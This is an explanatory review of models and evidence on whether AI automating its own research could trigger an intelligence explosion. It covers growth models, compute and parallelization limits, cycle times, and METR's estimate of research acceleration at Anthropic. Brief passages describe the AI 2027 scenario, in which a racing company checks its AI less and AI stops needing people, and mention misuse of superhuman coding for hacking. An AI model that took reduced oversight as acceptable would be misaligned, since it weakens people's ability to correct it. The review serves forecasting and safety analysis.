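Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have good reason to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers investors could increase at will, to the model. This would directly address the shortage of human labour.

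Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They model each step as higher productivity on the same task. They add that inventing new tasks could reduce output, since every essential task is another possible weak link.

This reply doesn't account for companies redesigning their business so that they no longer need a task. The historical data can't show how often that has happened. In their published instructions for the motor industry, Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to list only tasks that the industry did in 1950 and still does today, which excludes every task that firms have since eliminated. New firms built around AI could plausibly eliminate many more.

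Reorganizing a business takes time, however, and the payoff may come late. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a series of steps, where automating one step pays off mainly if AI can also do the steps next to it, because people then don't have to keep intervening. Gains in this model stay small until AI can handle long chains of steps, so modest gains so far are compatible with much larger ones later.

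Checking AI's work may be the hardest weak link to remove. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, human oversight, will prevent runaway growth. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, if 99% of the economy became unlimited, output would rise about sevenfold and then stop, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. But oversight is a weak link only if companies insist on it, and a company that fears losing a race can choose to check less, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

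### When research itself is automated

Coey's deepest objection is to the feedback loop in Jones and Tonetti's model. As in GATE, AI speeds up research only by raising output. The model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't improve itself without first making the whole economy richer. The model also assumes that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises very quickly. Its values for the whole economy amount to an r of one third, while most estimates for AI software are close to one. Coey suspects that AI will change such values anyway, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

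*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows how much the choice of feedback loop can matter. In its model, data from a task that machines already do makes them better at that task and helps them take over others, and the data does not depreciate. Growth then explodes in finite time even if tasks are very poor substitutes for one another, though that could still take a long time.

The economists answer that research has weak links too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes another economist Benjamin Jones's version of the argument, which is that if some steps of the research process are hard to improve, they limit what AI can add to the rest. In Charles Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix. How long that will remain true is an empirical question. TasteVal doesn't test this, because people had already chosen the problems.

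History is a better guide to the economy than to AI research. The tasks Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten, matter for GDP, but no AI company needs them to train its next model.

### Whether this contradicts AI 2027

Much of *AI 2027* is compatible with the weak-links view. Jones himself discusses AI that is superhuman at software engineering as a near-term risk. If unlimited software would add only 2% to GDP, an AI company could automate all its coding while national growth barely changed. Slow GDP growth in the late 2020s would therefore be poor evidence that AI research was progressing slowly.

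The scenario includes a weak link inside the laboratory, since the rest of research still limits progress after AI takes over the coding. It departs from the weak-links view of research a few months later, when Agent-4 surpasses the human researchers at that work too. Extending the weak-links argument to research would suggest that this step takes much longer, but Jones and Tonetti's model gives no estimate of how long because it has no separate AI research sector. The apple-picking model is better suited to the question, but nobody knows how many discoveries remain to be made.

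The disagreement about economic effects is clearer. In the "race" ending, AI no longer needs people by 2030, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's fast case the economy is growing by 6% or 7% a year in that year and still depends on human labour.

AI could be dangerous even if it accelerates the economy slowly. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, says the delay could give people time to deal with inequality and AI's existential risks. Jones's essay is less reassuring, because large benefits require almost every link in the chain to be strong, while breaking one link can be enough to do great harm. His example is someone using a superhuman coding system to hack the financial system or a virology lab, which could happen long before AI had much effect on growth.

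## Limits from compute, parallel work and the length of each cycle

If an AI company's systems could do every research task, the company would avoid the weak links that Charles Jones expects to slow the economy. But it would still have a finite stock of chips, and its experiments would still take time. Four physical limits could therefore slow or end an intelligence explosion: a shortage of compute for experiments, algorithms that help only in ever larger training runs, research steps that must happen in sequence, and a minimum length for each cycle of improvement.

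### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models. If chips are scarce, a million automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from company data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

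Whitfill and Wu first worked out what each value of the elasticity would mean for a company with a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above one, progress accelerates under the usual condition that r exceeds one. At exactly one, labour counts only in proportion to its share of the research input, so with a share of one third, r would have to exceed three. Below one, compute caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances (a negative β). They consider a negative β fairly implausible.

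To estimate the elasticity, they looked at what companies bought as prices changed. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted the equation

ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that if wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies would use about 2.6% more compute per researcher. At that value, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

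Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments instead of operations. As the largest models grow, experiments near their size need more compute, so the useful quantity may be research compute divided by training compute. When they added training compute to the equation, the estimated elasticity σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

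The two answers differ because they use different prices for compute. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when the cheaper input can replace the more expensive one. But models grew so fast that the price of one frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, as buyers do when the other input can't replace it.

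The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%.

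The first version's estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu report similar results in all their checks, but one way of calculating these prices lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold in their model.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and propose that companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute. The size of the differences between teams would matter a lot. The table shows how research effort responds to extra labour when compute stays fixed, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

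| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 times the effort | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 1.40 | 7 | About 300 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | No limit |

A trial that doubled the size of teams could rule out an elasticity near zero, but it would not easily distinguish 0.89 from 2.58. A hundredfold increase in team size would. No company could afford that with human researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute, and AI systems are easy to copy. Companies would also have to repeat the trial as their models grew, to find out whether larger models need larger experiments. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

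An elasticity just below one would rule out endless acceleration, but in the table research effort could still rise about 300-fold before reaching its limit.

The usual reply to the compute objection is that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose them more carefully and learn from small ones. If results from a model a thousandth of the frontier size reliably hold at full size, the company can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant. If AI became better at it than people are, the same chips would produce more progress. This is also why research taste has so much influence in the AI Futures Model.

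### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Compute also limits how much a company gains from the algorithms it already has. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

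Researchers took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, removed its modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7.

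Gundlach and colleagues found the missing efficiency when they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach modest accuracy and 29 times less to reach a stricter target. They extrapolated these results to the training budgets of 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 training budgets | Grows with scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
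| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | No |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | |

The two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold. The revision halved the part that depends on scale and left the rest at 2.6-fold. That 2.6-fold figure is the source of the very low rate of 1.09-fold a year in Tadepalli's list of efficiency estimates.

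That rate understates progress on a fixed stock of chips, because an invention whose benefit grows with scale can still help a lot at the scale a company already has. At the training budgets of 2017, switching to the Transformer gave a gain of about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress of about 76-fold even at very small scale, once they include other researchers' estimates for better data and a few further improvements. That is nearly 1.5-fold a year over 11 years. A company with fixed compute would get a jump from each new design but miss the further gains from running it at ever larger scale.

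The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twofold against a standard Transformer, which means zero progress. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% rate could therefore be right about it every year even if a company's methods did not change.

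Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show what could happen if compute stopped growing. The usual assumption is

ability = algorithm quality × training compute

Their extreme alternative is

ability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

Suppose a company has 100 units of training compute. Raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it again to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use it. Doubling compute to 200 would then raise ability to 40,000. Automated researchers working with a fixed number of chips could therefore accumulate ideas that have no effect until more chips arrive.

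They reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because compute was growing. A company has little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed compute budget while its budget grows every year. If the budget stopped growing, people or AI could look for such methods, as university laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Past data can't show how well it would work, since compute grew throughout the period they cover.

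Some of the ideas that work best at large scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in small tests, so a company without spare compute for larger tests might discard them.

The direction of the scale effect is well supported, but its size is much less certain, although Cunningham and colleagues regard the effect as conclusively shown. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from there to training runs of more than 10^22 operations. Few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The study also covers developments only up to 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length, a change that other researchers consider equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

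According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI chips over the next few years, but continued scaling of compute after that would require an economic transformation. If spending started at $500 billion a year and doubled annually, it would exceed today's world output within eight years.

The economist Basil Halperin has a paper on this limit, *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the concern as productivity growing too slowly to pay for continued investment in AI research. In September 2026 they listed the paper as forthcoming, and it does not appear to have come out by early December, so its model and dates are not yet known.

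### Work that can't happen side by side

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models of automated research have left out a limit on how far research can be split into parallel work. A factory with twice the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice. But a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, so extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and combine the results.

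Jones's equation allows for duplicated effort through λ, but it puts no limit on the speed of progress. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it a million times as fast. Under the equation, enough researchers could make any discovery in ten minutes. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run more of the tests in parallel, but someone has to develop it first.

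In Trammell's model, the effective research input is the smaller of the supply of researchers and the amount of research work that current tools can divide and recombine. Trammell calls these tools "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

A small change to Jones's equation shows why the speed at which these tools improve could matter as much as r. If AI does all the research, and the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^p, where A is algorithmic efficiency, the condition for acceleration becomes p × r > 1. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, which give r = 2, and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that the limit on parallel work applies from the start.

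| p | Rise in useful researchers when efficiency doubles | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 0.81 | 56 months |
| 0.75 | 1.68-fold | 0.90 | 79 months |
| 0.5 | 1.41-fold | 1 | 120 months |
| 0.25 | 1.19-fold | 1.11 | 200 months |

The first three rows match the cases Trammell describes: an explosion at full speed, a slower explosion, and fast but steady growth. With an r of 2, growth can still accelerate when coordination lags behind. Many published estimates of r are much closer to one, and at 1.07, Tadepalli's central value, acceleration would stop if p fell below about 0.93.

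Trammell does not estimate a delay in years, and says researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization technology improves. The argument shows that evidence of r above one is not enough to establish an explosion, but not that an explosion will be slow.

Parallel hardware can speed up AI research only so far, partly because some computations have to wait for earlier ones. A training run adjusts a model step by step, so beyond a certain point more chips let a company start more runs but don't shorten any of them. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many problems, including mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, contain chains of steps that no amount of parallel hardware can efficiently shorten. Their work concerns individual problems, not whole research programmes, but a programme can't be quicker than its longest chain of steps.

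The other source is coordination, since a million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and agree on which directions deserve more effort. Greater numbers also can't always make up for lower ability. In a conversation with Trammell published by Epoch AI, Anson Ho pointed out that even a trillion copies of GPT-3 couldn't speed up algorithmic progress without limit.

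Trammell acknowledges several things that could weaken the objection. AIs doing research can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the switch from people to AI might bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Developers can also make each AI smarter instead of adding more of them. Faster chips reduce the time taken by steps that must happen in sequence. Copies of one model currently tend to share the same biases, so a thousand of them explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would, but developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

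Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and the same amount of time to work on it, then noting the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit rises.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related experiment that METR ran on that problem. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, whereas human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. This doesn't settle the matter, because the agents may have run out of improvements they could find, as in the apple-picking model. Trammell's experiment would have to separate that effect from the inefficiency of working in parallel.

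### A minimum time for each cycle

Even a perfectly coordinated workforce must finish a better AI system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time". It might be seconds when an AI rewrites the software that surrounds it, months when a company trains a new model, and decades when engineers replace the main technology for making chips.

The standard equations leave this time out. In them, every improvement speeds up research the instant it occurs, however small it is. Ord's model, from August 2026, replaces the smooth curve with a staircase:

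A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Here A_n is the AI's ability after n cycles, f(A_n) is the gain from the next cycle, and T_n is the length of the nth cycle. Ord proves that ability reaches a vertical asymptote, meaning that it becomes infinite at a finite date, if and only if two conditions hold:

- The cycle lengths T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total (the "Zeno condition").
- The gains add up to infinity (the "boundlessness condition").

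If the cycle lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount of ability, so ability is still finite on that date. If infinitely many cycles fit before some date and their total gain has no upper limit, ability passes every level before that date.

There is an asymptote only if the cycles shorten fast enough that their total length has a limit. Suppose the nth cycle takes 12/n months, so the cycles last 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on. The first ten take 35 months, the first hundred take 62 and the first thousand take 90. The total grows slowly but has no limit, so there is no asymptote. If the nth cycle takes 12/n² months instead, all of them together take less than 20 months.

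Even weak gains, such as the same fixed amount each time, are sufficient if the cycles shrink fast enough, but strong gains can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. In most other models, the emphasis is instead on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

Solomonoff's 1985 example meets both conditions. In it, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after half a year and so on, because the AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. Ord notes that the example ignores the rising difficulty of making faster chips, and the money and time needed to build them.

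The next table compares Solomonoff's example with two kinds of progress in fixed six-month cycles. In the first, ability doubles every cycle. In the second, each cycle adds the square of current ability, so it grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806.

| Time | Solomonoff's shrinking cycles | Six-month cycles, doubling | Six-month cycles, squared gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 years | 2 | 16 | 1,806 |
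| 3 years | 4 | 64 | 10^13 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 128 | 10^26 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 256 | 10^52 |

Ability in the last column eventually grows faster than any exponential. An exponential multiplies ability by the same factor in each cycle, but here the factor itself grows, from 2 to 3, 7, 43 and 1,807. Ability is still finite after any number of cycles, but if the same rule worked continuously, with every gain feeding back immediately, it would become infinite after six months.

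In the standard equations, nearly all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, but this can't happen if cycles have a minimum length. The six-year singularity that Davidson and colleagues found in their simulation would therefore require the feedback loops to keep getting shorter without limit.

### What generation time changes in practice

Ruling out infinite ability is not very reassuring, because hardly anyone expected it. In the table, the series with no asymptote is far ahead of Solomonoff's until the last instant before the four years end. Ord adds that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve kept its ordinary shape, each year would bring a decade of progress.

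The length of the cycles matters most when the predicted explosion is fast. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 and a first doubling of about a year, ten doublings of efficiency take 56 months if better software joins the automated workforce immediately. They take 62 months if it joins only at the end of each three-month cycle, and 67 months with six-month cycles. The delay is modest because many cycles fit into that time.

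An r of 3 and a first doubling of one month gave ten doublings in 2.7 months. If training a new model takes three months, all ten would have to happen before the first improved model was ready. The calculation can be right only if most of the gains come from changes that need no new training run, such as better software around the model or more efficient ways to run it. Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. When the AI Futures Project added training runs to its own takeoff model, very fast takeoffs also became less likely.

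Ord sketches a more plausible course for an explosion. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, the cycles shorten and the growth rate rises. Once the cycles are as short as they can be, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, provided that each cycle multiplies ability by a similar factor. Progress then levels off as AI approaches the limits on its ability, which might come from the chips, the design of the networks or the lack of suitable data. The standard equation could describe the period of shortening cycles well and still be wrong about what follows.

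Measurements taken during such an explosion would not show how it will end. Suppose ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times as high, but this pattern never produces an asymptote. Whether one exists depends on all future gains and cycle lengths, and a few strong years could offset weak ones, or a few weak years could offset strong ones. Ord considers an estimate of r above one to be limited evidence of an explosion. He suggests that AI companies report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

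A time horizon that rose rapidly towards infinity would also be poor evidence. It would mean that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kind of tasks METR uses, not infinitely intelligent, and it would not by itself shorten any cycle. This weakens one reason to care whether the horizon trend bends upwards, a feature that strongly influenced the early dates in the AI Futures Model.

In *AI 2027*, about six months pass between Agent-3 and Agent-4, and only a few more months before superintelligence, so there is time for very few cycles. Ord's theorem doesn't rule out reaching superintelligence in so few cycles, since it sets no limit on the gain from a single cycle, but each new model would have to be enormously better than the one before.

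## Where the models part, and how much AI already speeds up research

Most of these models build on the same equation for the production of ideas but add different assumptions. In the table, "projected" means that compute follows a path the modeller chose in advance.

| Model | What drives progress | Can AI do everything? | Elasticity of substitution | Compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
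| Whitfill and colleagues | Training and experimental compute | Not modelled | Not modelled | Projected | Dates |
| AI Futures Model | Automated coding, research taste and compute | Yes | 0.33 between coding tasks, 0.87 between labour and compute | Projected | Dates |
| Kwa | Automated research tasks and compute | Never quite | 0 between tasks, 1 between labour and compute | Projected | Date of 99% automation |
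| Eth and Davidson | Automated researchers improving software | Yes, from the start | Perfect substitutes | Fixed | Condition |
| Tadepalli | AI's capability and efficiency | Never quite | 0.61 between tasks | Fixed | Two conditions |
| Whitfill and Wu | Research labour and experiments | Yes, from the start | 2.58 or about 0 between labour and compute | Fixed | Condition |
| Davidson (2023) | Automated research and rising investment | Yes | Low between tasks | Grows with investment | Dates |
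| GATE | Investment in chips and research | Yes | 0.61 between tasks | Grows with investment | Dates and growth rates |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | Research sectors that help one another | Share set by the user | Differs between versions | Grows with investment | Condition |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines taking over tasks | Yes, or all but 3% of tasks | 0.3 between tasks | Not separate from other machines | Growth rates |
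| Apple-picking model | Improvements that AI or people find | Only those within its reach | Perfect within AI's reach, none beyond | Set by the budget | Condition |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI's help with algorithms | Not required | Left to measurement | Fixed in the basic version | Condition |

Much of the disagreement about dates comes from one guess about how much AI must still improve before it can do all the research. This guess appears as the compute requirement in Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, the slowness parameter in Kwa's model, and the threshold for an Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model. Dates also depend on how fast compute grows.

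Disagreement about takeoff depends more on r and on the elasticity of substitution. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research today would help with all of these. The current speed-up indicates how far automation has come, and its growth indicates whether bottlenecks are cancelling the gains. But forecasters use "speed-up" to mean either labour uplift, which is the factor by which AI multiplies its users' output, or the pace of progress, which is the speed of overall AI progress relative to its historical rate.

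### From trials to staff surveys

In early 2025, METR ran an influential randomized trial of labour uplift, or how much AI speeds up people's work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had saved them time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

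That result is now out of date, and the method has become harder to use. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks he or she was assigned to do without AI. The missing developers and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger.

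A survey avoids this problem but depends on what people believe about their own work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, most of them outside the leading AI companies, how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR expected that difference, because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth their time. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though it adds little to the project.

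Respondents estimated the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR had reasons to suspect that these answers were exaggerated. Its own employees, who knew about the earlier overestimates, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could see had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be representative.

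Anthropic's staff report larger gains. Their fourfold estimate from April 2026 came from a poll about Mythos Preview, which 130 people answered on the company's internal messaging system. METR suspects that respondents to such polls count all the time AI saves them, including on tasks they would have skipped without it. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had criticized the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

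Measures of output have problems too. Anthropic itself said the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison that comes closer to measuring research judgment, in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

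Anthropic has also published a graph of how the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extended those trends. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal.

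Automation levels measure the share of tasks automated, not how much faster research gets. In Kwa's model, going from 50% to 73% automation makes research only about 13% faster. The same graph of automation levels could therefore accompany a large or a small change in the pace of progress.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic let METR look for such a change from inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

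METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

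Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

The trend's shape is also open to interpretation. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at the old rate. METR's graph adds several unreleased models, which make that explanation much less plausible. dprkay finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits well. A lasting speed-up of that size would still be large and is well inside METR's range.

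The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and says that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But better methods could still produce a similar curve without any help from AI. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability by April, and attributed this to models trained to reason at length.

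Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, though METR could still report its conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The published evidence is mostly the index and the estimates based on it. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

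The hidden evidence may not be decisive. METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about what caused the acceleration, though they can examine the acceleration itself in the public index.

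Anthropic's own statements had been moving in the same direction. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the company had passed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

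The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon reach the level of "dramatically accelerated progress". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already reached that level. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

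Some news summaries described the finding too broadly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems" about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. On messier work, Naam found that the task lengths estimated from AI's benchmark scores, at 80% success, were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam's comparison concerns other companies and does not contradict METR's estimate, but it is a reason not to assume that every useful ability is improving twice as fast.

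### Why the pace understates the uplift

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into an estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, measured on a log scale, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. This is a much larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because labour is only one input to progress.

AI progress depends on training compute as well as algorithmic efficiency, and better researchers speed up only the efficiency. Suppose that each normally accounts for half of progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve 2.4 times as fast to raise the overall pace to 1.7:

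0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7

Improvements in efficiency need experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important and multiply each other, the speed of research grows with the square root of labour. A 2.4-fold speedup then requires a labour uplift of 2.4 squared, or about 5.8.

| Labour uplift | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
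| 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 3 |

A 1.7-fold labour uplift would therefore make overall progress only about 15% faster. The 1.4- to 2-fold gains in METR's survey would make it 9–21% faster, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April would make it about 50% faster.

Cotra does a similar calculation for METR's doubling and gets a labour uplift factor of roughly four to nine. That is only enough to reach the new pace. AI's contribution must keep rising to sustain it, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate.

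Suppose, for example, that efficiency normally triples each year and that β is 0.3. After six months at 2.4 times the normal rate, efficiency is about 2.2 times as high as it would otherwise have been. Further improvements are harder to find, so research would slow by about 21% if nothing else changed. Labour uplift must rise from 5.8 to about 9 to maintain the same pace.

Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the uplift needed today is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12. Cotra explains that a tenfold uplift is more like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company than like giving each of them nine colleagues, since ten people get less than ten times as much valuable work done.

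The agreement between these figures depends on giving labour and experiments equal weight. Kwa's model gives labour much less weight. With a labour exponent of 0.2, making algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast would require an uplift of about 80, which in that model means AI doing almost 99% of research tasks. Anthropic had almost certainly not reached that level by October. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or tasks can replace one another more easily, or METR's estimate of AI's contribution is too high.

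METR's result is therefore also some evidence against models that assume compute or a few human tasks already hold back most of the gains from AI. It doesn't rule out bottlenecks that appear later, when AI labour is far more plentiful relative to chips.

### A threshold for acceleration that sustains itself

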